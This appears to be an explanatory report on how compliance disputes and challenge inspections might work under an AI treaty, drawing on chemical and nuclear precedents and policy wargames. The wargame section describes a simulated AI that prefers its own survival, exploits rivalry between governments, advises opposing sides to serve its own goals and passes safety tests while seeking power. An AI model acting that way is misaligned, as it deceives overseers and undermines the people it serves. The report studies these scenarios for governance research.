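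They expected many governments to resent a challenge made without private talks first, although talks give a guilty state time to remove evidence. Both treaties say that members should, whenever possible, first make "every effort" to settle their concerns through consultation. Chalmers and Wingo (2024), in *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, a study for the Open Nuclear Network, found no agreed test of when a government has done so. During the negotiations some states, including India, Israel and Pakistan, wanted consultation to be compulsory before any inspection. Others feared that it would delay inspectors until the traces of an explosion had faded. The word "should" left the disagreement unresolved. Diplomats began drafting guidelines in 2002 and shelved them a year later.

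This gap could decide a vote, because a request for an inspection under the test-ban treaty must include either the results of consultation or the accuser's reasons for not trying it. A council member that wants to protect B can therefore always reply that A gave up too soon.

Formal consultation has a poor record in the cases Chalmers and Wingo examine. In 2021, 45 states questioned Russia under the Chemical Weapons Convention about the poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, and Russia responded with questions of its own. When Germany and six other states asked in 2023 whether Russia had used riot-control agents in combat in Ukraine, Russia denied it and sent Germany a request in return. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, Russia submitted 23 working papers about laboratories in Ukraine in 2022, 13 of which were versions of its original questions.

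Private talks have worked better. Britain reported in 2003 that informal, confidential contacts had settled some of its doubts about other countries' chemical declarations, and that some of those countries had invited it to visit a site. Chalmers and Wingo conclude that building confidence privately is easier than resolving concerns in public. But if State A relies on private talks, it has little proof of its efforts to show a council.

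An AI treaty could avoid much of this argument by setting a deadline for answering requests for clarification and specifying that the accuser has done enough once the deadline passes. The test-ban treaty gives a state 48 hours to answer and the chemical convention allows ten days, but neither specifies that the accuser has then done enough. Adding that provision might help State A more than a better satellite would.

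### A challenge inspection on paper

Governments began rehearsing challenge inspections before they had finished negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention. In June 1992, Spain submitted a report on one rehearsal to the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva forum where the convention was negotiated. Tucker reports that at least eight countries had run trials by 2002, but with teams of only about ten inspectors.

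British officials concluded from their own trials that they could offer some form of access to even the most sensitive building. They also learned that inspectors suspected overly helpful hosts of steering them. In one trial, the player acting as the accuser's observer arrived with a list of intelligence to collect, so the hosts confined him to a small room. He then called a press conference and accused them of hiding essential information.

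Experts at the 2002 workshop worked through an entire dispute on paper. In the scenario, the United States suspects the fictional Democratic Independent Republic of Erehwon of making chemical weapons at a commercial complex. Its evidence is a doctor's second-hand report, an intercepted telephone call about missing ingredients, and infrared images of unusual work at night. The United States requests an inspection on the morning of 1 July, and the council doesn't have the votes to stop it.

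Erehwon then delays the inspection for almost as long as the rules allow. It proposes a wider perimeter and keeps the advance party waiting for the other inspectors and their equipment. It opens the site at 5 a.m. on 7 July, exactly 108 hours after the first inspectors landed and nearly six days after the request.

Inside, the inspectors find that Erehwon has sent the workers home. In the research laboratory they may enter only five of the 15 rooms, chosen at random by number, and all five are empty. They ask to take samples from drums that seem to contain chemical waste, but Erehwon offers them waste water instead, and they detect nothing illegal in it. After 84 hours they leave with several ambiguities unresolved, and Erehwon demands damages for a frivolous accusation.

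The laboratory visit could have revealed very little, though it looked fair. If Erehwon had hidden its work in a single room, the inspectors would have had a one-in-three chance of picking it, less than the minimum 40% chance of detection that deterrence required in the inspection game with the original numbers. Some of the experts thought random selection was the wrong technique for the laboratory, since it works best in places that look identical and serve the same purpose, such as a row of storage bunkers. Several would have let the inspectors walk past every open door before choosing five rooms.

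The experts also doubted that inspectors would ever catch a violator in the act, because a guilty state would rather accept the political damage of closing a room than let them see inside it. They therefore advised the accuser to say at the outset that an inspection might not find proof, and that this wouldn't establish innocence. This is sensible, but it gives an innocent state less reason to cooperate. Erehwon gains little by opening the other ten rooms if a clean inspection won't clear it.

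The organisers had written every move in advance, so the workshop recorded what experts thought of the procedure rather than how governments would behave. Its participants came from North America, Western Europe and South Africa, and none of them represented the kind of government they expected to accuse.

### From a table in Snezhinsk to a desert in Jordan

American and Russian specialists gave their players more freedom when they met in the Russian town of Snezhinsk in October 1998 to rehearse test-ban inspections. In the first of two games, one country wrote the scenario and played the inspected state, while the other supplied the inspectors. They swapped roles for the second game.

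Both scenarios begin with a small seismic event that the accused state blames on a mine. In the American scenario, Pacifica says that workers at a coal mine accidentally set off all their explosives at once, but it has little more than newspaper articles to support this. In the written scenario, the council approves an inspection by 32 votes to 11 with three abstentions, so three fewer votes in favour would have stopped it.

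The Russian inspectors placed 30 seismometers four kilometres apart in a grid and kept moving some of them to try to cover all 1,000 square kilometres. The Americans first visited places they considered suspicious, which tended to resemble the sites where the United States had tested its own weapons. The explosion was not at any of the first five places where the Americans put seismometers. Both teams eventually found it, and the Americans located it to within 400 metres.

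The games also exposed several clauses that the two sides could read differently:

- **The first flight.** Inspectors may fly over the area for up to 12 hours. The American team thought it could save unused hours for later, but the evaluators believed that the negotiators had intended one flight at the start.
- **Spare instruments.** Ten of the 30 seismometers were officially spares, a term the treaty doesn't define. Both sides agreed to use all 30, but a less helpful host could have insisted that ten stay in their boxes until others broke.
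- **Photography.** The inspected state may provide its own camera operator. With only one operator aboard, the inspectors couldn't film and take still pictures at the same time.
- **Approved equipment.** The Russian inspectors used a mobile laboratory that wasn't on the agreed list. The Americans let them keep it.

When the Russians played the hosts, they tended to refuse anything the treaty didn't explicitly permit. A state could do a lot to obstruct an inspection using clauses like these and still claim that it had followed the rules.

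A misunderstanding during the exercise is perhaps its most useful result for anyone designing a compliance dispute. The Americans generating data for the inspected side had real trouble producing it on time, and the Russian inspectors thought they were stalling, even though both countries had planned the exercise together and everyone knew it was a game. State A would presumably find it even harder to recognise an innocent delay by State B.

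The Snezhinsk exercise couldn't show whether inspectors would clear an innocent state, because each side had included an illegal explosion in its scenario. Each had also added an early leak of argon-37, a radioactive gas that is almost conclusive evidence of an underground nuclear explosion but can take months to reach the surface. The hosts were cooperative, and the players compressed 25 days into two and a half days. The players mostly skipped arguments over restricted areas, and the Russians mentioned only afterwards that they would have closed some places to the Americans.

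The test-ban organisation held a field rehearsal in Jordan in November and December 2014. Over five weeks, inspectors searched an area of nearly 1,000 square kilometres near the Dead Sea, which stood in for a fictional state called Maridia. They brought about 150 tonnes of equipment and tried 15 of the 17 techniques the treaty allows. The exercise tested whether a team could get its instruments into the field and make them work together, which cannot be tested in a tabletop exercise. It was less informative about whether governments would vote to send the team, or what they would do with its report. Chalmers and Wingo similarly argue that, in the treaty's preparations as a whole, consultation has received far less attention than monitoring and inspection.

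A more recent tabletop exercise dealt more directly with politics. *Irreversibility and Compliance in Regional Nuclear Disarmament* (Yanikömer, 2025) describes how the research consortium VeSPoTec brought experts together for a day and a half in April 2025 to simulate the disarmament of three fictional nuclear-armed states. The participants first designed a regional verification body, then negotiated separate measures for each state because the states' arsenals and stocks of nuclear material differed. In the last phase, the organisers introduced political tension, low trust and technical uncertainty.

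Technical and political views differed, particularly on how to make disarmament hard to reverse. The players also favoured limited oversight. Yanikömer attributes this partly to the roles, since every team represented a nuclear-armed state and none represented countries that might have wanted stricter inspections. An AI exercise with only American and Chinese teams could have the same bias, and its organisers could test for this by adding a third team whose country has no advanced AI industry.

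### North Korea, 1992 to 1994

The accused states in the chemical and test-ban scenarios all stayed in their treaties, but North Korea announced that it would leave a treaty rather than admit inspectors to two buildings.

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, but its inspection agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) took effect only in April 1992. In May it declared its nuclear material, including roughly 90 grams of plutonium that it said it had separated in 1990, in a single operation on damaged fuel rods from its reactor at Yongbyon.

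The agency's inspectors took samples, and laboratories used them to check this account. Ageing plutonium slowly produces americium, so the amount of americium in a sample indicates when the plutonium was last purified. The samples suggested that there had been several operations between 1989 and 1991. The plutonium also didn't match the waste that was supposed to have come from the same operation. The agency had good reason to think the declaration was incomplete, but it couldn't tell whether the missing plutonium amounted to a few more grams or enough for a bomb.

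More waste might have provided the answer. American satellite photographs showed two undeclared sites at Yongbyon that appeared to store it, but North Korea described them as military facilities and refused access. On 9 February 1993 Hans Blix, the agency's director general, demanded a special inspection, the IAEA's nearest equivalent to a challenge inspection. North Korea refused again. Later that month the agency's board looked at the photographs and gave North Korea a month to comply. North Korea objected that the agency was relying on intelligence from a hostile state. On 12 March North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty, giving the required three months' notice.

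On 1 April the board found North Korea in breach of its inspection agreement and referred the case to the United Nations Security Council. In May the Council called on North Korea to reconsider but imposed no sanctions. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, a day before it would have taken effect, after talks with the United States. The following spring it unloaded the reactor's fuel without letting inspectors set aside the rods that could have revealed the reactor's history. In October 1994 North Korea and the United States agreed to freeze the plutonium programme and put off the disputed inspection for years. That agreement collapsed before the inspection took place. North Korea announced its withdrawal again in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

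North Korea's case had features that designers of an AI treaty would want. Physical samples contradicted the declaration, and an international agency demanded the inspection, although the photographs came from a rival government. North Korea could still refuse, and each further step depended on what other governments were willing to risk. Its refusal gave the board a clearer basis for action than the plutonium evidence did, because the board only had to establish that the agency could not verify the declaration, not that North Korea had built a weapon.

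### Letting an anomaly trigger the inspection

If governments are reluctant to accuse one another, a treaty could have the monitoring system start an inspection. This was one proposal from a research event in April 2026, where about 60 people spent two days studying an arms-control database from the Alva Myrdal Centre, which researches nuclear disarmament at Uppsala University in Sweden. The database covers 99 verification mechanisms in agreements made between 1959 and 2015.

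*Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla et al., 2026) sorts the mechanisms by who inspects. In treaties between two states, the states inspect each other under 58 of 61 mechanisms. In treaties with more members, international institutions carry out nearly half. Institutions carry out only 21% of all mechanisms but nine of the 13 used to verify a challenge. This is some evidence that negotiators prefer a neutral body when they expect an accusation. But the counts describe what governments wrote into their treaties, and a provision can go unused for decades.

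*Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) scores 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on features such as the depth of access and whether a state can delay or reject an inspection. The START I treaty on American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons scored highest, at 58.69, while the Biological Weapons Convention scored 18.82. More dangerous weapons had stricter verification, by about 14 points on average, but there were large exceptions. Wan and colleagues attribute the highest scores mainly to political symmetry between the parties. The scores depend on weights they chose, though readers can change these in an online tool.

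Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026) propose automatic triggers for challenge inspections in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* They recommend a new international inspectorate with a monitoring network that continuously gathers data on electricity, chip exports and cloud computing use. An anomaly in the data could set off a challenge inspection without any government having to make an accusation. They argue that formal challenges go unused when the violator has a powerful patron. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, however, no one appears to have used the procedure against any state, even one without such a patron.

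They also suggest that protecting national technical means would be new for a treaty with many members, because all ten clauses in the database that forbid interference with such means come from two-party treaties. But the test-ban treaty, which 44 states must ratify before it takes effect, already contains such a clause, so AI negotiators would have a model to copy.

An automatic trigger could solve the problem of the first accusation. If several data centres received inspectors every month, a visit would carry little stigma, and A wouldn't need to reveal a source. The trigger would also be the kind of public commitment that improves deterrence in the inspection game, provided no one could quietly switch it off.

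The network could produce too many false alarms. Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave the calibration of the triggers to future work, but a hypothetical example shows why it matters. Suppose the network monitors 1,000 large data centres and wrongly flags 1% of them each month, which makes 120 false alarms a year. If two of the sites also carry out forbidden training runs and the network detects both, only two of the year's 122 alarms are real. This is the base-rate problem from the earlier Bayesian example, except that here every alarm sends out a team.

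Those teams would soon run short of inspectors. The Erehwon scenario assumed 30 inspectors, 108 hours of waiting and 84 hours of inspection, for a total of eight days. Responding to 122 alarms a year would therefore take 122 × 30 × 8 ≈ 29,000 inspector-days. The chemical weapons inspectorate has about 100 inspectors, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues. Those inspectors could work a combined total of perhaps 20,000 days a year if they did nothing else.

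Lowering the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would cut false alarms to 12 a year, but a less sensitive trigger would miss more violations. State B could study the threshold and keep its covert programme just below it. Or it could cause harmless anomalies at a dozen sites and wait for the inspectors to become tired and unpopular.

A better design might use the anomaly to trigger a compulsory explanation instead of an inspection. B would have, say, 72 hours to provide electricity bills and maintenance records, and inspectors would visit only if these didn't account for the anomaly. If nine in ten false alarms ended there, the original 120 would lead to 12 visits. A council could still be able to stop a visit by a large majority, as in the Chemical Weapons Convention. The design would keep the main benefit of not requiring any government to make the first move.

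A trigger cannot force a country to grant access, though. In North Korea, laboratory results served much the same purpose that Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose for anomalies, and the country still refused access. Wan and colleagues expect that an AI treaty could more easily include reporting and triggers than deep access to systems. If they are right, a sensitive trigger could raise suspicions faster than inspectors with limited access could resolve them.

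### What changes at a data centre

Inspection procedures under the chemical weapons and test-ban treaties can bring inspectors to a site in about six days, which is fast enough to interrupt a 27-day training run. But an operator can delete records much faster. Argon-37 from a nuclear test has a half-life of 35 days, so almost 90% of it remains after six days, and no government can make it decay faster. Plutonium at Yongbyon contained evidence of its history whether or not North Korea kept honest records. Chips contain no comparable evidence unless someone has designed them to log their activity.

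Applying the Chemical Weapons Convention's managed access rules to data centres would make the inspectors' work even harder. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site lists measures an inspected state may take to protect its secrets, including covering computers and logging them off. Inspectors at a chemical plant can still examine the pipes and tanks under these measures, but at a data centre they would have little left to examine except the building.

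Watching the exits would not help much either. Chemical inspectors may check goods vehicles that leave the site, but not people or their private cars. Those rules make it hard to remove a large drum, but the weights of an advanced model could be carried out on a drive in someone's pocket or sent through a cable. An AI inspectorate would have to monitor network connections, and it would need experts in computer forensics. Tucker noted in 2002 that the chemical inspectorate had none. Such specialists would be expensive. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of international inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, compared with $500,000 to $3 million for senior engineers at leading AI companies.

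Even full access to the hardware wouldn't settle what State B had used it for, because the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. The nerve agent sarin, by contrast, has no civilian use, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out.

Random selection should work better here than it did in Erehwon's laboratory, because racks of AI chips look alike and usually do similar work. If a forbidden run had used a quarter of the racks at a very large site, and inspectors chose ten racks at random, the chance that none of the ten had been used in the run would be 0.75^10, or about 6%. Inspectors could leave the other racks closed, which would protect most of B's secrets. The 6% figure holds only if each rack has kept a reliable record of its work.

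The duty to keep records therefore has to begin long before a dispute. A treaty could require operators to store tamper-resistant logs where no operator can delete them alone, and make a gap in the logs a breach in itself. The IAEA's board took a similar approach when it acted on North Korea's failure to let the agency verify its declaration. Under such a rule, State B's six weeks of missing logs would violate the treaty whatever the chips had computed. A software fault that left a gap in an honest company's logs would also be a violation, unless the negotiators agreed on how much data an operator could lose by accident.

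## Negotiation exercises: what teams demand and who can get a deal

A rule that made missing logs a breach would help State A, but State B and State A's own companies would have to accept it first. Several organisers have simulated this earlier stage, in which teams decide how much verification to demand and what to give up for it.

### Five nuclear powers and a draft treaty

On 27 April 2026, students from American University's Semester in Washington programme were the first to play a simulation by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American non-profit. Erath (2026), who chaired the session, describes it in *Students Learn Valuable Diplomacy Lessons In Arms Control Simulation*.

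Five teams represented the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom, the nuclear-weapon states that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises. They had to finish negotiating a fictional treaty on AI in nuclear command and control, the systems through which leaders receive warnings and order the use of nuclear weapons. Its core provisions required humans to make any decision to use those weapons. Presidents Biden and Xi had endorsed this principle in November 2024 but included no way to verify it.

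Each team received the draft treaty and a summary of its country's position, including what the country wanted and what it could not concede. The teams first met separately to settle their positions and take instructions from their "capitals". In the first joint session, they mostly read formal statements and tried to learn what the others wanted. After consulting again, they began to bargain seriously.

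The teams had two and a half hours in all and didn't finish the treaty. Most participants thought they would probably have failed even with more time. China's team wanted to tie the treaty to pledges not to use nuclear weapons first (No First Use). The teams also discussed whether to let in other countries with nuclear weapons, including Israel and North Korea, but they found verification the hardest point.

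The draft let each state choose from a "menu" of ways to assure the others that it was complying. Some students liked this flexibility, but others thought it made cheating too easy. The US team insisted on strict verification, while other teams preferred to trust that each state would comply out of self-interest.

Their position was defensible. No government wants a software error to start a nuclear war, so complying may be the better choice even if nobody is watching. But a government that feared a surprise attack on its leaders might be tempted to automate its retaliation, and it would have good reason to hide this.

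Human control is also very hard to observe. A satellite can photograph the power lines of a data centre, but it can't show whether an officer weighs a computer's recommendation or approves it automatically. Even an inspector standing next to the officer might not be able to tell. Most of the evidence would be in software and written procedures that nuclear powers guard more closely than almost anything else.

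### Why the late compromise may have failed

Near the end, the teams considered a compromise that would have required each state to accept several means of verification but given it some choice of which ones. The proposal attracted interest but not consensus. Erath doesn't say which teams held out or why.

Suppose the menu has five methods that work independently and would reveal a violation with probabilities of 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 60%. A state that plans to cheat will choose the weakest methods it can.

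| Number of methods each state must accept | Chance of detecting a state that picks the weakest |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 15% |
| 3 | 32% |
| 4 | 59% |
| 5 | 84% |

In the one-round inspection game with the original numbers, deterrence required at least a 40% chance of detection. To reach that level, a state would have to accept four of the five methods, which would leave it hardly any choice. If the compromise required only two or three, it would annoy the teams that wanted a free choice without giving the Americans a high enough chance of detection to deter cheating.

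The teams might have done better to argue about which methods the menu should include. If they had removed the three weakest, each state could have chosen freely between the other two and still faced at least a 40% chance of detection. But the teams would have had to decide which methods were too weak, and a menu appeals to negotiators partly because it lets them avoid that decision.

A state's choice from the menu could also start a dispute. State A might take State B's preference for weak methods as a sign of guilt, when B was only protecting secrets unrelated to the treaty.

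### Instructions from home

The US team also had conflicting instructions, which warned that Congress would expect robust verification but that American industry would need protection from foreign inspection of its technology. Treaties usually give all parties the same inspection rights, so if American inspectors could examine the software in a Chinese command centre, Chinese inspectors could ask to see the American equivalent, including any parts that private contractors had written.

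In Coe and Vaynman's model, the state that fears cheating sets the minimum amount of monitoring, and the state under inspection sets the maximum. The American students received both limits from their own government, so they could fail to find an acceptable level of access before speaking to the Chinese team.

Managed access is the usual answer to this problem, but five teams with two and a half hours hardly had time to start negotiating it. The drafters would have to specify which systems inspectors could examine, who would accompany them and what they could record.

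Several participants said that agreement would have been relatively easy without their governments back home. In several cases, the hardest negotiation was between a delegation and its own government. The official US–China dialogue on AI could face a similar problem. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that competition between the two countries leaves any discussion of AI safety vulnerable to concerns over intent, access, verification and security.

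The deadlock is weak evidence about real governments, because the organisers wrote the instructions that produced it and designed the simulation to resemble real negotiations that run into difficulty over verification. The participants' reactions are better evidence. All five teams agreed from the start that humans should stay in control, but the students were surprised by how little this agreement helped once they had to work out how to verify human control.

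Participants had also underestimated the chair's importance. Erath several times proposed compromises that combined points from different delegations, and participants came to value having someone whose main aim was a treaty rather than a good result for one country. A real chair would have less authority over delegations than a senior policy director has over a room of students.

The teams never agreed on a treaty, so the exercise included no compliance dispute or inspection. The Center is developing a variation about negotiations between US government agencies, which could show how a delegation ends up with instructions to demand inspections abroad and prevent them at home.

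### A pause when Washington wants one

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, runs exercises about a more drastic agreement, a pause in the development of advanced AI. Steven Adler, an AI researcher, played in one of the group's exercises based on *AI 2027*. He describes about a dozen people around a conference table, including one who played the US president, another who played the president's chief of staff, and a third who played the entire AI safety community. Each 30-minute round represented a few months, during which the AI became more capable.

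Adler played the AI, and dice determined its values. It would choose its own survival over what was right for humanity, though it wasn't evil. In games like this one, the teams negotiate with each other while another player may be working against them all.

Another participant compared two of the group's exercises, which differed in which government took the danger seriously. In the first, the US government was much more worried about an AI takeover, and much more competent, than the organisers expect in reality. It led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible. This closely resembled the plan in *AI 2040*, a written scenario that AI Futures Project presents as a recommendation rather than a prediction. The pause succeeded, and the humans won easily.

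In the second exercise, "Optimal China", China was the worried and competent government. Its team considered both an AI takeover and American dominance of AI unacceptable. The other players, including those representing Europe and the leading AI companies, acted roughly as they expected their real counterparts would. China couldn't get a pause, and the AIs won easily.

### What each side could get without a deal

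The participant attributes the difference mainly to what each country could expect if negotiations failed. The United States had far more computing power, so without a deal it would probably win the race, at some risk of losing control of its AI. China would probably lose and face the same risk. In the first game, China therefore had reason to accept almost any agreement that gave it a share of the future. It made a counterproposal but couldn't persuade even economic partners such as Brazil to support it, because they were afraid to oppose the United States.

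Suppose, to illustrate the bargaining, that the benefits of advanced AI are worth 100 points. The winner of a race takes them all, and an AI takeover leaves everyone with nothing. The United States has a 90% chance of winning the race. A worried government thinks the chance of a takeover is 40% in a race and 10% with a pause. An unworried government thinks a pause wouldn't change the risk.

A worried United States expects 0.6 × 0.9 × 100 = 54 points from racing. If it agrees to a pause in return for a share s of the benefits, it expects 0.9 × s, so it should accept any share of more than 60 points. An unworried United States should insist on more than 90 points, the value of its lead. By the same reasoning, China should accept no less than 10 points if it is unworried and about 7 if it is worried.

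| | Least the US accepts | Least China accepts | Points left to bargain over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried US, unworried China | 60 | 10 | 30 |
| Unworried US, worried China | 90 | 7 | 3 |
| Unworried US, worried China that insists on 30 | 90 | 30 | None |

The first row resembles the first game. The United States has a reason to offer China a generous share, and China has a reason to accept even a small one.

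"Optimal China" looks more like the last row. The participant concluded that China had nothing to offer a leading rival that didn't care about the risk. The second row suggests that China could have offered to accept American dominance in return for a pause, but its role ruled this out. A China that feared only a takeover might have got a deal, though a bad one.

Verification would put even the bad deal at risk. If inspections exposed American secrets worth 4 points, the loss would cancel all the gains in the second row, where the United States sees little danger in AI and so has little reason to accept foreign inspectors. In the first row, where the United States is worried about AI, there would still be plenty to bargain over.

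The example treats each country as a single decision-maker, but in "Optimal China" the leading American AI company mattered too, and the participant describes it as another potential obstacle to a deal. During a power struggle inside an American AI company, it also became important who physically controlled the computers and who wrote the AI's instructions. If something similar happened during an inspection, the government that had promised access might not be able to provide it.

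### Nine months to close the gap

"Optimal China" began about nine months before superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, arrived. China could put all its resources into closing the compute gap and still be in a difficult position, because nine months is very little time to obtain chips and build data centres for them.

With more time, China might have improved its bargaining position without changing anyone's mind about the risk. If it had raised its chance of winning the race from 10% to 35%, the United States, still unworried, would have needed only 65 points. China could then have had its 30, with 5 left to bargain over.

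Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, replied that China could have played more boldly. He agreed that its position was rough, but he would like to replay the scenario to see whether China could win by pushing harder for a deal early on. His objection is a good one, because the outcome may reflect one team's caution as much as China's leverage. It also raises a problem for game designers, because a bolder China might frighten the United States into a pause or convince American leaders that they had to win the race quickly.

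At one point in the game, non-nuclear missiles destroyed data centres that held much of the world's computing power. This made Taiwan, which makes most advanced AI chips, more important. Suppose Taiwan adds 4% to the world's stock of chips each month. If missiles destroy 80% of the stock, the same monthly output adds 20% to what remains.

The strikes would also make any surviving covert programme more dangerous. A hidden site with 1% of the world's chips before the attack would have 5% afterwards. A treaty that tolerated small gaps in a country's declarations would then be too lax, and inspectors would need to track new chips from the factories at least as closely as they monitored the surviving data centres.

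AI advisers further complicated the politics. In the participant's account, everyone strategically important came to need them once the systems were capable enough, and the AIs used any conflict between humans to advance their own goals. A compliance dispute would give them an excellent opportunity, because an AI could advise State A to distrust State B's explanation while another copy of it advised State B to refuse access. The drafters of chemical and nuclear treaties never had to consider this problem, though the participant doubts that real AIs will be as persuasive as those in the game.

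The AI companies' safety tests also failed to detect the problem. The AI sought power but observed some ethical limits, and the tests mainly checked for flagrant misbehaviour that it would have avoided anyway. Inspectors who relied on the test results would have seen no sign that the system was dangerous.

### How far two games can go

Any comparison of the two games is limited because each was run only once and the main evidence about them comes from a player. The exercises took place under the Chatham House rule, which lets participants report what happened but not who took part or who said what. The player therefore didn't reveal their own role, so readers can't tell whether the judgement that China had no leverage came from someone who played China, the United States or the AI.

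The AI's goals could vary too, not just the worried government. The AI player draws them at random from a range that includes benign and hostile ones, so an unlucky draw could have made the second game harder whatever China did. To separate these causes, the organisers would need to run a game under alternative conditions. The 43 games of Intelligence Rising, a much larger collection, were not set up as that sort of experiment either.

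The organiser, AI Futures Project, is unsure how China would respond, so the players who represented China had to guess. Its *Plan A*, a list of research topics from July 2026, includes the questions of how the Chinese Communist Party would view such a deal and whether a less transparent version would be easier to achieve politically.

The account of the two games doesn't describe any inspections or how countries checked that their rivals had paused. It gives some evidence about who has the leverage to get an agreement, but almost none about whether the agreement would last if one country accused another of cheating.

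American experts already disagree about whether to use that leverage. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants AI safety agreements that would probably constrain China's AI development somewhat and American capabilities only modestly. In the example, a confident leader would be expected to seek roughly this kind of uneven bargain. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* objects that his approach treats a dialogue about reducing risk as if it were an arms-control negotiation.

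### Talks, classrooms and UN events

Experts from the two countries have also used role-play in unofficial talks (Track 2 dialogues). At one, according to DefenseScoop (2024), participants discussed a scenario in which one country's weapon hits a plane and kills a pilot from the other country. The organisers called the countries Green-Land and Blue-Land. They wanted partly to show how hard it would be to prove that an algorithm had made a mistake and that nobody had intended the attack.

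This resembles one part of a compliance dispute, in which the accused government has an innocent explanation but the evidence for it is in software that its rival can't examine. But the scenario concerned an accident rather than a breach of an AI treaty, and the role-play, as an official described it, didn't involve an inspection. It was meant to persuade participants that broad principles wouldn't be enough in a real incident.

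A longer-running dialogue might suit a treaty exercise. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) have held 14 rounds of talks on AI and security since October 2019, according to CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) points out that participants can explore ideas before their governments have settled on a position. They could therefore try out forms of managed access without committing anyone to them. No simulated inspection from these talks appears to be public.

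Obvia's *Simuvaction on AI 2026* describes a game held near Paris in March 2026, in which university students simulated a meeting of the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental initiative on responsible AI. They prepared for weeks and wrote position papers, then had two days of negotiation exercises and a day of simulation. The programme didn't include an inspection, but some students played lobbyists and journalists, which organisers of a treaty game could usefully copy. In the nuclear simulation, American industry was only a line in the US team's instructions, whereas a lobbyist in the room could have objected to each new proposal for access.

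At Georgia Tech, faculty members spent half a day playing governments and AI companies in a crisis that included cyberattacks and an AI-enabled biological threat. They debated and coordinated policy responses, but the game wasn't about a treaty, and the university's report mentions no inspections. The player representing China closed the country's borders and brought back pandemic-era lockdowns, which the simulation's director said he could never have predicted. One player's decision can change the course of a whole game, which is another reason to be cautious about the result of "Optimal China".

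Auracelle AI Governance Labs and Bath Spa University have developed what may be the exercise closest in purpose to a compliance dispute. They presented it for a session at the 2026 forum of the World Summit on the Information Society, a UN process on digital policy. According to ITU's *Testing AI Governance Before Deployment*, their wargames test whether a policy or treaty clause holds when adversaries put pressure on it and coalitions break apart. The session description sets out a method but gives no results or example of an inspection. Organisers could use the method to test the menu clause that divided the students. They could give one team a covert programme and let it choose how the other teams may check its compliance.

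## Intelligence Rising: what happened to agreements in 43 games

Players of Intelligence Rising can sign an AI treaty and break it in secret. The game grew out of a three-person role-play in Oxford in 2017, which "did not end well", according to *Intelligence Rising* by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge. Researchers at several universities then gave it rules. Gruetzemacher and colleagues draw lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours in all.

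### How a turn works

The two government teams usually represent the United States and China, and the two company teams represent a technology company from each country, such as Alphabet and Tencent. Most teams have two or three players. *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, a set of introductory slides for players, describes four to six rounds of about half an hour each. According to CSER, each round represents two years.

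A round begins with negotiation. Each team then chooses two policy actions, at least one of them public, and assigns its AI researchers, known as talent, to projects. Policy actions are open-ended, so a government might offer visas to researchers, blockade Taiwan or propose a treaty. Teams use a budget and three kinds of power to carry out these actions. Soft power covers persuasion and legislation, hard power is military, and cyber power lets a team hack its rivals or defend itself.

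Teams use talent to advance along a technology tree, in which earlier AI advances unlock later ones. The online version used in the 43 games has two branches, one for language and models of the world and one for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). The fourth and highest level leads to "radically transformative AI", systems that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

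The facilitator settles uncertain actions by rolling six-sided dice, counting each five or six as a success, and then narrates what happens next. Teams can keep some of their moves secret, which the facilitator resolves privately. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2019) describes a debrief at the end where the facilitator reveals whatever is still hidden. Players can therefore find out who cheated, which governments under a real treaty might never do.

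A team wins by safely developing the most advanced AI, or by holding its budget or one of its powers three points above the next highest for a full turn. Everyone loses if someone develops that AI without enough safety work, or if global stability falls to zero. In one example, stability starts at 7 out of 10 and is down to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn.

### A treaty turn with invented odds

When the teams agree to limit AI, the facilitator can use an optional rule called the defection check. Each party secretly tells the facilitator whether it will comply or try to cheat, knowing roughly how easy cheating would be. The more effort the parties have put into verification, the harder it is to cheat.

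The odds in this example are invented, because Gruetzemacher and colleagues don't publish any for this rule. In the third round, the two governments agree to ban research at the fourth level of the tree, and both companies support the ban. The US team uses its public action to sign the treaty. It uses its other action for cyber defence instead of an inspectorate, because Chinese hackers stole research from Alphabet in the previous round. The Chinese team also signs and secretly builds up its cyber power, which leaves the treaty without inspectors.

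Suppose that, with so little verification, a secret project stays hidden if the facilitator rolls a three or higher. If both governments had spent an action on inspections, it would have stayed hidden only on a five or six. To succeed, the project also needs at least one five or six when the team rolls one die for each unit of talent it commits.

| Dice committed to the secret project | Chance that it succeeds | Succeeds and stays hidden, little verification | Succeeds and stays hidden, strong verification |
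|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 22% | 11% |
| 3 | 70% | 47% | 23% |
| 5 | 87% | 58% | 29% |

Alphabet has five dice to spare and Tencent has one. Stronger verification would cut Alphabet's chance of a hidden breakthrough from 58% to 29%, but its spare dice would still give it a better chance than Tencent, which has a 22% chance with hardly any verification.

If Alphabet cheats and the roll exposes it after the Chinese team has used both its actions, that team can't respond until the next turn. The forbidden training run at the 150-megawatt site took 27 days, so Alphabet could fit 27 such runs into a two-year turn. Consultation, bargaining over access and the inspection would all take place within one turn, unless a team used an action to demand them. Gruetzemacher and colleagues don't describe any team doing so.

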